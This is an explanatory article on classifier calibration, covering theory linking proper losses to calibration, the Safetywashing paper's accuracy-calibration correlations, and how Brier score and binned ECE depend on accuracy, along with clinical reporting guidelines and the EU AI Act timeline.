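A network with the lowest possible loss on all images would be both perfectly calibrated and as accurate as any classifier could be. Real networks stop well short of that minimum, and Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) studied the calibration of such networks in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*.

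They first show that logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, can minimize a proper loss as well as its form allows and still be miscalibrated. In their example, each case is a single number *x*. Cases with label 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and cases with label 1 between −1 and 3. The label is certainly 0 below −1 and certainly 1 above 1, and in between the two labels are equally likely. The true probability of label 1 therefore jumps at −1 and again at 1, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest loss gives label 1 a probability of 0.75 at about *x* = 0.76, where the true probability is 0.5, and 0.85 at about *x* = 1.2, where it is 1. Logistic regression could instead predict 0.5 for every case, which would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss would be higher.

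What goes wrong here is that someone could easily improve the finished classifier by rewriting its outputs, for example by replacing every 0.75 with 0.5. Błasiok and colleagues turn this into a general condition. They define the post-processing gap as the largest reduction in loss that anyone could get by applying a simple correction to the outputs:

$$\text{pGap}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))^2\big] - \inf_{\kappa}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\kappa(f(x)))^2\big]$$

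Here $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of label 1, $y$ is the true label (0 or 1), and $\kappa$ is the correction. The correction depends only on the predicted probability, not directly on the image. The amount it adds or subtracts must also change gradually. For example, between two probabilities that differ by 0.1, it can change by at most 0.1.

Their main theorem relates this gap to the smooth calibration error, or smCE, a relative of ECE that uses gradually changing weights instead of bins:

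$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \text{pGap}(f) \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}(f)$$

So a classifier has a small calibration error exactly when no simple correction would reduce its loss much. The network that reports 0.7 when the truth is 0.6 has a smCE of 0.1, and correcting it reduces the loss by 0.01, which is the smallest gain the theorem allows for that smCE. A classifier's smCE is therefore certain to be below 0.02 only if the largest possible gain is below 0.0004. The paper proves a similar result for NLL, with the corrections applied to the logit.

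A trained network would plausibly meet this condition because such a correction takes only a few extra layers. If the correction would noticeably lower the loss, further training should produce it, or the developers could add the layers and train again. Błasiok and colleagues call this reasoning heuristic, but they prove a version of it for an idealized training method that minimizes the loss plus a penalty of λ for each unit of a network's complexity. A correction that adds at most one unit raises the penalty by at most λ. If it also lowered the loss by more than λ, the corrected network would have a lower total, so the original would not have been the minimum. The best network therefore has a gap of at most λ and a smCE of at most √λ.

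The proof assumes that training finds the true minimum, that the set of possible networks includes every corrected version of each network, and that there are only two labels. It also assumes that training minimizes the loss on all images from the source, not only those collected. This last assumption failed for the networks of 2017, which overfitted small datasets. Temperature scaling, a simple correction, lowered their loss on new images. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that newer networks are better calibrated because they train on so much data that lowering the training loss also lowers the loss on new images.

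The condition is also independent of accuracy. Pavlovic's program that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 meets it, because changing 0.7 to any other value wouldn't lower its loss. The theorem gives a reason to expect thorough training with a proper loss and plenty of data to produce calibrated networks. Such training also tends to make networks accurate, which could explain why accuracy and calibration went together in 2021. Raising accuracy in some other way wouldn't necessarily improve calibration.

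### From the training images to new ones

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, had already approached the difference between training images and new images through experiments. They split the ECE on test images into two parts:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

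This holds for any two positive numbers. The substance is in two empirical claims about networks trained with NLL. One is that they are nearly always well calibrated on their own training images, even when they still mislabel many of them. The other is that ECE differs between training and test images by no more than classification error does. Together they imply, roughly, that

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \lesssim \bigl|\text{error}_{\text{test}} - \text{error}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

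A network that does about as well on new images as on its training images should then be well calibrated.

To test this, Carrell and colleagues used CIFAR-5m, a collection of about six million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. Their main task was to tell cars from trucks. They trained a small ViT on 10,000 images for 100 passes. Early on, it mislabelled more than 20% of the test images, but its ECE was below 5% on both training and test images. Later, as it memorised its training images, its test error continued to fall while its test ECE rose. By the end, its training error and training ECE were close to zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error. That is about as badly calibrated as an overconfident network can be, because it was almost certain of every label, including the wrong ones.

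A second ViT was trained on new images throughout, a million in all, so it could not memorize them. Its test ECE stayed at or below about 5% over a wide range of test errors. The researchers also tracked several other designs through training, including ResNets, DenseNets, AlexNet and MLP-Mixer, and the gap in ECE still did not exceed the gap in classification error. Experiments with ten labels gave similar results.

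This helps explain why the 2017 and 2021 studies reached such different results. Accuracy on new images can rise while the gap between training and test error either shrinks or grows. Suppose one network mislabels 20% of its training images and 21% of the test images, and a larger one mislabels none of its training images and 10% of the test images. The larger network is much more accurate, but under the rule its ECE can be as high as 10%, compared with 1% for the smaller one. Enlarging a network on a fixed dataset, as Guo and colleagues did, can have this effect. Collecting more training images usually lowers test error and also narrows the gap, so in that case the rule predicts that accuracy and calibration will improve together.

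But the rule gives only an upper limit, which is often loose. The 110-layer ResNet of 2017 mislabelled 27.8% of its CIFAR-100 test images. If it had learned its training images perfectly, the rule would have allowed any ECE up to 27.8%, and its actual ECE was 16.5%. The limit is even less useful for networks like those of Minderer and colleagues, many of which had ECEs between 1% and 3%. Unless the gap in classification error is about that small, the limit can't be used to predict which of two such networks is better calibrated. This may be why hundreds of millions of extra pre-training images made no visible difference to ECE after temperature scaling.

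Carrell and colleagues say neither of their claims is universally true, and their experiments left out pre-training and data augmentation. Both claims also require training with ordinary NLL, so ConvNeXt, whose recipe uses label smoothing, isn't a fair test of their argument. ConvNeXt still poses a problem for the broader view, because many developers use such recipes to raise accuracy.

### What later work has changed

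Mathematicians have since proved parts of both arguments for finite training data. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, showed that smCE on new images is at most the smCE on the training images plus a term that grows with the complexity of the set of possible networks and shrinks with the amount of data. This is close to a formal version of the decomposition by Carrell and colleagues. They also proved that training a two-layer network can achieve low classification error and low smCE together, but the proof covers only two labels and training data that such a network can separate by a clear margin. In this result, more training steps reduce calibration error on the training data but increase the complexity term.

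Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, replaced the abstract complexity penalty with an ordinary penalty on the size of the fitted function. They also checked the assumption that the set of possible classifiers includes all the corrected versions. For kernel methods, a standard type of classifier that is easier to analyse than a neural network, the assumption held in one case where the input was a single number, but generally failed when the input had more numbers. The second case is more relevant here because an image consists of thousands of numbers. They could still prove that calibration error becomes small in that case, but with a weaker guarantee.

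The results for two labels are harder to extend to ImageNet's thousand labels. According to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), the number of examples needed to measure smooth calibration of the whole probability vector grows exponentially with the number of labels. Top-label calibration avoids this problem. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved that, for any number of labels, a classifier has perfect top-label calibration exactly when no correction based on its confidence would lower its loss. They still have to assume that training makes every easy improvement of this kind.

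It is doubtful that gains in accuracy bring calibration with them in ordinary image classifiers. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and split its loss after each epoch into calibration error and refinement error, the part that recalibration cannot remove. The two errors were lowest at different epochs. Developers often keep the version of a network with the lowest loss on held-out images, but in this experiment that version was still miscalibrated and was not the best at separating right labels from wrong ones. Berta and colleagues recommend choosing the version with the lowest loss *after* temperature scaling and then applying the scaling. In their tests, this gave a lower final loss across several kinds of network and data.

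They also note that networks calibrated after a single pass through a huge dataset tend to lose their calibration in fine-tuning, which makes many passes through a smaller dataset. Most image classifiers learn their final labels through fine-tuning, including nearly all of those in the 2021 study, so good calibration from pre-training may not last until deployment.

The theory also predicts that calibration depends much more on how a network was trained than on how accurate it is. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on language models, treating the possible answers to a question as labels. Models trained only to predict text, which amounts to minimizing NLL, were mostly well calibrated when they answered without first reasoning step by step. Among these models, calibration error was not correlated with accuracy, and models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as much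 larger ones. Of three versions of one model, the two trained only with proper losses were better calibrated than the third, which was clearly miscalibrated. The third had been trained further with Direct Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to favour preferred answers and doesn't use a proper loss.

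## The view that calibration is a separate safety property

If calibration depends mainly on how developers train a network, then the network's accuracy may not help much in predicting its calibration. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) take this position and therefore count work on calibration as separate progress on safety. Most of their paper is about language models, but they also tested the claim on image classifiers.

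If models score higher on a safety test whenever they become more capable, meaning better at general tasks, a developer can train a larger model and present the gain in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They want tests that can detect "differential safety progress", which is improvement in safety beyond what greater capability brings.

ImageNet-A shows what they have in mind. Hendrycks, Basart and others built it from photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, as a test of robustness. But when Ren and colleagues ranked published networks by accuracy on ImageNet-A and by accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, the two rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of 97.9%. A developer who reports a better score on ImageNet-A has therefore probably just built a more accurate network. (Hendrycks and Basart are also authors of the 2024 paper, so this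 is a verdict on their own dataset. They allow that it may have measured something distinct in earlier networks.)

The argument is also about where researchers should spend their time. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post by four of the same authors, takes its title from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that methods tuned to a fixed amount of computing power tend to lose out to methods that can use more of it. Applying this to safety, the post argues that capabilities will keep improving anyway, so safety researchers should work on the problems that won't shrink as they do. Calibration is one of those problems if it doesn't improve with accuracy.

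### Earlier versions of the idea

Hendrycks contributed the idea for the 2024 paper and had worked on both of its subjects before. When Ren and colleagues define their calibration measure, they cite a 2019 paper by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika on using pre-training to improve robustness and uncertainty estimates. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that research should make AI systems safer than they would become by default as capabilities rise. Ren and colleagues describe that paper as a philosophical discussion with narrow empirical analysis. They name AugMix and PixMix, two methods by Hendrycks and others that alter the training images, as examples of the research it calls for. These methods made networks more robust without necessarily making them more capable in general.

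In the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Basart (2021) had already treated calibration as one part of robustness, alongside resistance to adversarial examples and the detection of unfamiliar images. Basart argues for studying these parts separately so that researchers can make progress on each, but also states that all methods so far for repairing calibration reduce accuracy. That is wrong, because temperature scaling, which dates from 2017, doesn't change the labels a classifier predicts. The mistake matters here because losing accuracy would be a much bigger obstacle to repairing calibration.

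The 2024 paper added a numerical test of whether a safety property is separate from capability. It argues against trusting verbal arguments on this point, because equally plausible ones support both sides for most of the properties it studied.

### How the test works

For image classifiers, the test has four steps:

1. Collect published networks and record the accuracy of each on ImageNet. This serves as the measure of capability.
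2. Measure each network's calibration error on ImageNet.
3. Subtract the error from 1, so that a higher score means better calibration.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and this score.

The main measure of error is the RMS calibration error,

$$\text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\big[(P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid C=c) - c)^2\big]}$$

where *C* is the confidence. It is a close relative of ECE, but squaring the gaps gives large ones more influence. For Pavlovic's nine pictures, whose ECE was 0.104, the RMS calibration error is about 0.125, because the bin with the gap of 0.2 counts for more.

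Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the networks. If *d* is the difference between a network's two ranks, and no two of the *n* networks tie, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, Guo and colleagues tested five networks on CIFAR-100 in 2017. LeNet ranks fifth for accuracy and first for ECE, so its *d* is 4 and it adds 16 to the sum. Two of the others have a *d* of 2 and two have a *d* of 0, so the sum is 24 and the correlation is 1 − 144/120 = −0.2. After temperature scaling, only LeNet and the Wide ResNet have different ranks in the two orders, each by one place. The sum falls to 2 and the correlation rises to 0.9. Five networks are far too few to draw general conclusions from, but the example shows that recalibrating networks before comparing them can greatly change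 the correlation.

Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 15% means 0.15, and they count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they report a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests that measure much the same thing, and an average of 67.5% between pairs of capability tests for chat models. These figures help in judging what a high correlation is, but they don't justify a cutoff of 40% rather than 30% or 50%.

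### The results

On ImageNet, the correlation between accuracy and calibration was 15.2%, so more accurate networks tended to be better calibrated, but only weakly. Ren and colleagues made the same comparison for language models on three sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU (many school and university subjects), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and MedQA (medicine). "Base" models are trained only to predict text, and "chat" models are then trained further to follow instructions.

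| Test | Models | RMS calibration error | The same after temperature scaling | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | image classifiers | 15.2% | not given | 98.5% |
| MMLU | chat | 20.1% | −8.2% | 95.5% |
| MMLU | base | 2.5% | −35.9% | 98.6% |
| PIQA | chat | 47.9% | −7.0% | 99.2% |
| PIQA | base | 31.9% | −11.1% | 98.1% |
| MedQA | chat | 38.6% | 31.0% | 83.4% |
| MedQA | base | 41.2% | 12.4% | 98.7% |

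The two measures give very different results. By the Brier score, calibration looks almost identical to accuracy, mainly because the score includes a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend the RMS calibration error for comparing different models. They accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but they don't trust researchers to limit it to that use. Their example is ImageNet-C, where Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed robustness measures that took ordinary accuracy into account, but later researchers drifted back to measures that didn't.

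The paper concludes that RMS calibration error clearly measures something distinct, and that its results didn't change significantly with the dataset or with temperature scaling. The table supports this less well than the text suggests. Two of the language results, 47.9% and 41.2%, are above the paper's own cutoff. Temperature scaling lowered all six language correlations, four of them below zero, and the paper doesn't report the correlation after temperature scaling for image classifiers. The 2017 example went in the opposite direction, so the language results are a poor guide to how temperature scaling would change the 15.2%.

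### How much a correlation of 15% establishes

With so few networks, a correlation of 15% is not a precise estimate. The usual way to get a rough 95% interval is the Fisher transformation, which converts the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is nearly the same size everywhere:

$$\text{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The calibration test included 44 image classifiers, according to the paper's methods section. For *r* = 0.152 and *n* = 44, the formula gives 0.153 ± 0.306, which converts back to an interval from about −15% to 43%. The data are therefore compatible with both a weak tendency for more accurate networks to be worse calibrated and a positive correlation above the 40% cutoff.

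The true uncertainty is probably larger. The appendix lists only 27 networks for the calibration test, which gives an interval of about −24% to 50%. The formula also assumes that the networks are independent, and many of these aren't. Twelve of the 27 belong to ConvNeXt or its successor ConvNeXt V2, and five are versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. If related networks tend to share calibration problems, twelve of them provide much less information than twelve unrelated ones.

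A correlation near zero can also hide a strong relationship, because the RMS calibration error treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. For example, five networks in order of rising accuracy could be overconfident by 10 points, overconfident by 5, perfectly calibrated, underconfident by 5 and underconfident by 10. Confidence relative to accuracy falls steadily from one network to the next, but the sizes of the errors are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 10, and their rank correlation with accuracy is exactly zero. This may matter in practice, because the networks of 2017 were overconfident and Hekler and colleagues found newer ones, including ConvNeXt, to be underconfident.

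Rank correlations also ignore the size of the differences between scores. nostalgebraist, commenting on the post, pointed out that a developer is unlikely to advertise a safety score that barely changes between models, however closely it follows capability, and suggested also measuring how much the scores vary. adamk, who was not speaking for the other authors, largely agreed. This could matter a lot for calibration. If ECE rose steadily from 1.0% to 1.7% as a family of networks grew more accurate, the correlation would be −100%, but few users would notice the change.

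adamk and colleagues have a fairly good reply to all this, because they claim less for the correlations than the paper's tone implies. In the comments, adamk calls them a practical starting point for finding out which safety problems will remain as models grow, and says that they depend on the choice of models and might not hold for more capable ones. Another commenter, shash42, objected that newer models may be both more capable and safer simply because their developers also applied newer safety methods. adamk agreed that a correlation doesn't show a causal connection, and suggested comparing only models with similar training.

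For the Brier score, the same formula with 27 networks gives an interval from about 97% to 99%, far above the interval for the RMS calibration error. Even if the true correlation for the RMS calibration error were 50% rather than below 40%, the networks' accuracy ranks would account for only 25% (the square of 50%) of the variation in their calibration ranks. The most important conclusion therefore holds despite the uncertainty. A buyer choosing between two classifiers could not safely infer from their accuracies which is better calibrated, and would have to measure it. The stronger claim, that accuracy and calibration are unrelated, needs more evidence than one correlation from a few dozen networks.

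### Distinct from capability, but does it matter for safety?

Even if the correlation really is close to zero, this would show only that the RMS calibration error measures something other than accuracy, not that what it measures is important. A "safety score" assigned to each network at random would also have a near-zero correlation with accuracy, so it would pass the same test.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that a low correlation "does not necessarily speak to the quality of the benchmark", and they repeat the point about tests of social bias, most of which also had low correlations. The fairest reading is that researchers first need a reason to think that a test captures a property that safety requires, and can then use the correlation to help decide whether that property needs separate work.

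The paper says very little about the first step for calibration. It gives arguments for and against most of the other areas it covers but skips them for calibration, saying that few people have debated it. It mentions only that critics mostly find calibration too easy or not important enough. Calibration's importance depends on what people do with a classifier's confidence, so no correlation between accuracy and calibration can settle whether it is important.

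The complaint that calibration is too easy deserves more attention. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed most of ConvNeXt's calibration error on ImageNet. If that is usually enough, calibration may stay uncorrelated with accuracy for years without being a hard research problem. Whoever deploys the classifier still has to measure calibration and fit the number, so it remains a separate task. But the case for putting scarce research effort into calibration would then rest on what temperature scaling can't fix, such as miscalibration on images unlike the ones used to fit it.

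### Properties that improve with capability

The criterion might also lead researchers to neglect properties that safety requires. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognise pedestrians. More accurate networks do this better, so a test of it would probably correlate strongly with general accuracy, and Ren and colleagues would advise safety researchers to work on other problems. But recognising pedestrians still matters for safety. Likewise, if gains in accuracy did improve calibration, calibration would take less separate work to achieve but would be just as necessary.

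adamk and colleagues can answer that their advice is about who should do the work. They think that safety researchers can leave such properties to the researchers who work on capabilities, and should spend their own limited time and computing power on problems that greater capability won't solve. They are also explicit that a test can correlate with capability because it captures the safety property badly, and so misses the cases where the two come apart.

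This answer is reasonable for planning a research programme, but it doesn't help much with a decision about deployment. A property that will improve as models become more capable may still not be good enough in the network that a hospital installs next year. The hospital has to check everything that its use of the network depends on, including properties that are likely to be better in five years.

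The same post also encourages developers to find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that each new model is automatically safer. On that view, a low correlation between accuracy and calibration is a sign of unfinished work. If developers adopted a recipe under which every gain in accuracy also improved calibration, the correlation would rise, and Ren and colleagues would count this as a reason to move researchers to other problems. The 15.2% figure therefore describes the networks and training methods of its time. The theory of Błasiok and colleagues gives some reason to think that such a recipe is possible.

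### Clinical guidelines

Medical researchers have separate names for these properties and report them separately. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for studies of models that estimate a patient's probability of having or developing a condition. The checklist replaced a 2015 version and covers both older statistical models and machine learning. The second of two survey rounds on its contents had 200 respondents from 27 countries.

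One of the checklist's 27 main items is that researchers should specify all the measures and plots they used to evaluate a model, for example those for discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. Discrimination is how well the model's estimates separate patients with the condition from patients without it. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. For calibration, Collins and colleagues recommend a plot with a smoothed curve.

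Other items cover recalibration. Researchers should describe any adjustments they make to a model after testing it, including those for particular groups of patients or settings. They should also report whether they recalibrated after correcting for class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. Suppose that a disease affects 1 patient in 100, but developers train a network on equal numbers of scans with and without it, and the network is perfectly calibrated on that mixture. If the network is 90% confident that the disease is present, the odds are 9 to 1. Among real patients, the odds before the scan are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds after it are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. The network still ranks every pair of patients in the same order, so its AUROC is unchanged, and only a check of calibration would reveal the problem.

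Collins and colleagues describe the checklist as a minimum for transparent reporting. It doesn't set a standard of performance or prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. The paper also lists a separate guideline, CLAIM, for AI studies in medical imaging. Since the checklist mentions calibration as an example in brackets, researchers could arguably follow the wording without measuring it. But the glossary defines model evaluation as estimating discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, so a study that left out calibration would not meet that definition. None of this depends on a low correlation between calibration and accuracy, because such a model outputs a probability, and a wrong probability is a fault whether or not more accurate models tend to have fewer of them.

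### The EU AI Act

European law is less specific. The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes certain biometric systems and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Providers must declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use.

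The article mentions neither calibration nor confidence. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", and providers may declare a calibration error, but the wording does not specifically require them to. If providers declared only accuracy, a hospital that planned to skip reviewing high-confidence images could not tell a calibrated classifier from an equally accurate but overconfident one.

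These duties don't apply yet. The first were due to start on 2 August 2026 and the rest by 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards on how to comply were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under existing EU safety law. For AI in such products, the amendment also lets the Commission limit the application of Article 15 where other EU law already gives equal or better protection, and requires it to specify those cases by August 2027. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

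## Whether the answer depends on how calibration is measured

Ren and colleagues found a 15.2% correlation between accuracy and calibration when they measured calibration by RMS calibration error, but 98.5% when they used the Brier score. They attributed the difference mainly to a term in the Brier score that shrinks as accuracy rises. The algebra supports this explanation, but it also shows that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on accuracy in other ways.

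### How accuracy enters the Brier score

Top-label calibration depends only on each prediction's confidence and whether its label is right, so Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, treat it as a problem with two outcomes. Let *C* be the confidence, and let *A* be 1 if the chosen label is right and 0 if wrong. The top-label Brier score is the average of $(C-A)^2$.

Take all the images that get some confidence *c*, and let $a(c)$ be the classifier's accuracy on them. Each right label adds $(1-c)^2$ to the score and each wrong one adds $c^2$, so the average over these images is

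$$a(c)\,(1-c)^2 + (1-a(c))\,c^2 = (c-a(c))^2 + a(c)\,(1-a(c))$$

(Both sides expand to $c^2 - 2c\,a(c) + a(c)$.) Averaging over all levels of confidence gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(C-a(C))^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a(C)\,(1-a(C))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The refinement term depends on how well confidence separates right labels from wrong ones. It is zero if the labels at each level of confidence are all right or all wrong, and largest if half the labels at every level are right.

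Here are two classifiers that give every image the same confidence:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The 70% accurate classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is more than twice that of the 90% accurate classifier, which is underconfident by ten points.

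*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) uses a finer split, which shows exactly where accuracy comes in. With *a* for the classifier's overall accuracy, the refinement term is

$$a(1-a) - \text{Var}(a(C))$$

The variance, called sharpness, is large when the classifier is much more accurate on its high-confidence images than on its low-confidence ones. In a forecast of rain, the quantity in the place of $a(1-a)$ depends only on how often it rains, but in the right-or-wrong version it depends on *a*, the classifier's own accuracy. The paper's description of this quantity as intrinsic to the problem and unrelated to the classifier is therefore true of the rain forecast but not of the right-or-wrong version. The Brier score is a poor way to compare the calibration of different classifiers because their accuracies can differ. It works well for comparing two corrections to the same classifier,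 because $a(1-a)$ is the same for both if neither changes any labels.

Squaring the calibration error makes the imbalance worse. Raising accuracy from 70% to 90% lowers $a(1-a)$ by 0.12, whereas correcting an error of five points on every image lowers the calibration term by only 0.0025. On the vision transformer that Chidambaram and Ge tested, temperature scaling cut ECE from 9.42% to 2.59% but lowered the Brier score only from 0.2273 to 0.2195. That fall of 0.0078 is close to the expected $0.0942^2 - 0.0259^2 = 0.0082$. Among networks with widely different accuracies, ranking by Brier score will therefore give almost the same order as ranking by accuracy.

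NLL behaves the same way. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that every proper loss splits into a calibration term and a remainder. For a classifier with constant confidence, the remainder in the right-or-wrong NLL is $-a\ln a - (1-a)\ln(1-a)$, which also shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. NLL therefore also favours the miscalibrated classifier in the table, which scores 0.36 against the other's 0.61.

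Minderer and colleagues found a way to use these scores anyway. They fitted a straight line that predicts a network's Brier score from its classification error, measured how far each network lay above or below the line, and did the same for NLL. The differences between model families were similar to those found with ECE, which is some evidence that they are real. It isn't conclusive, because a network can lie below the line through better refinement as well as better calibration.

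### Two errors in a binned ECE

ECE has no refinement term. But researchers have to estimate it by sorting predictions into bins, and this causes two errors in opposite directions.

Wide bins can hide miscalibration because overconfidence on some images cancels out underconfidence on others. Suppose a bin holds 100 images with confidence 0.82, of which the classifier gets 92 right, and 100 images with confidence 0.88, of which it gets 78 right. The classifier is underconfident by ten points on the first group and overconfident by ten points on the second. But the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured gap is zero.

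Kumar and colleagues proved that binning a classifier's outputs can lower its calibration error but never raise it. They also showed that, for any choice of bins, the binned error can be zero when the true error is at least 0.49. To test the effect in practice, they took a VGG-16 network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They used 20,000 validation images to recalibrate it, 5,000 to place bins of equal size and 25,000 to measure the error. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the RMS calibration error appeared to be about 0.02. The estimate rose as they added bins, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin estimate. They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, and also when they used ECE instead of RMS error.

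The placement of the bins matters as well as their number. Chidambaram and Ge report that the vision transformer, after temperature scaling, has an ECE of 2.59% with 15 bins of equal width, but 5.46% on a variant whose 15 bins adapt to where the predictions lie.

Narrow bins have the opposite fault, because chance gaps count as miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 500 images a confidence of 0.5, it will rarely get exactly 250 of them right. In a bin of *n* images with true accuracy *p*, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of

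$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance gaps in different directions don't cancel. The table gives the average gap that a perfectly calibrated classifier would show in a single bin:

| Images in the bin | 50% accuracy | 80% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
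| 2,500 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, call this a "noise floor". If researchers use extra images only to make the bins narrower, the measured error of a perfectly calibrated classifier never approaches zero. They also warn that the choice of bins is arbitrary enough for an analyst to fudge the result, which is a problem for a regulator who wants a universal standard.

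Their own measure needs no bins. It sorts the predictions by confidence, keeps a running total of $A - C$ divided by the number of images, and records the total's largest distance from zero. For a perfectly calibrated classifier and 40,000 images, this distance would average at most about 0.003. Overconfidence and underconfidence at neighbouring levels of confidence partly cancel in the total, so the measure gives them less weight than an exact ECE would.

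### How the number of bins can reverse the trend

The noise matters for this debate because it is larger for less accurate networks, as the table shows. Minderer and colleagues worked this out for the squared version of ECE, where the noise adds on average

$$\frac{\text{Var}(A-C)}{n}$$

in a bin of *n* images. Once accuracy is above 50%, raising it reduces this amount in two ways. Right and wrong labels become less evenly mixed, so *A* varies less, and confidence usually follows right and wrong more closely, so *A* and *C* differ less.

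They then plotted ECE against classification error for BiT networks that differed in size and pre-training, all after temperature scaling. The points lay close to a straight line, but the number of bins determined whether the more accurate networks appeared better or worse calibrated. Using more bins adds noise, which raises ECE most for the less accurate networks.

This result is a warning about small differences in particular. The main results of the 2021 study use 100 bins of 400 images each. At that size, a perfectly calibrated bin with 80% accuracy would show an average gap of 1.6 points, and some whole networks in the study had an ECE of only 1.0%. (The noise in a whole network's ECE is usually smaller than that, because an accurate network has many bins where it is right almost every time.)

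However, noise is a poor explanation for the study's finding that larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images. The larger networks were also more accurate, so noise should have made them look better calibrated relative to the smaller ones, and may have hidden part of the difference. Cancellation within bins could still have made the smaller networks look better calibrated than they were, but nothing in the study suggests that it affected them more than the larger ones.

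Noise of this kind is too small to produce differences of five or ten points, like those between LeNet and the ResNets of 2017.

Minderer and colleagues recommend considering accuracy and ECE together. When they changed the number of bins or how they placed them, the ranking by ECE sometimes changed, but the list of Pareto-optimal networks rarely did, because the networks differed so much in accuracy. That list is useful for choosing a network, but it doesn't help to decide whether accuracy and calibration are related, because the most accurate network is always on it, however badly calibrated it is.

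### Why even an exact ECE depends on accuracy

Suppose that two networks give every image a confidence of 0.95, and that one is right 70% of the time and the other 90%. Their exact ECEs are 0.25 and 0.05. Neither network adjusts its confidence to the image, and both always give the same number, yet one looks five times better calibrated. For any constant confidence *q* above the accuracy *a*,

$$\text{ECE} = q - a$$

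so each extra point of accuracy takes a point off the ECE. This comes on top of the limit of $1-a$ that classification error sets on average overconfidence.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend this to confidence that varies. Their experiments are on language models, but the algebra applies to any classifier. They imagine two models with the same spread of confidence on their right answers, with mean $\mu_1$, and the same spread on their wrong answers, with mean $\mu_0$. The models differ only in how often they are right. If both are overconfident in every bin, ECE is just mean confidence minus accuracy, which rearranges to

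$$\text{ECE} = (1-a)\,\mu_0 - a\,(1-\mu_1)$$

Higher accuracy shrinks the first part and enlarges the part subtracted from it, so ECE falls. For example, if mean confidence is 0.95 on right answers and 0.80 on wrong ones, ECE is 0.205 at 70% accuracy and 0.035 at 90%. Both models are equally confident in their wrong answers, but the more accurate one gives fewer of them.

The effect reverses when the classifier is underconfident. If its constant confidence $q$ is below its accuracy $a$, ECE is $a-q$, so each extra percentage point of accuracy raises ECE by one point.

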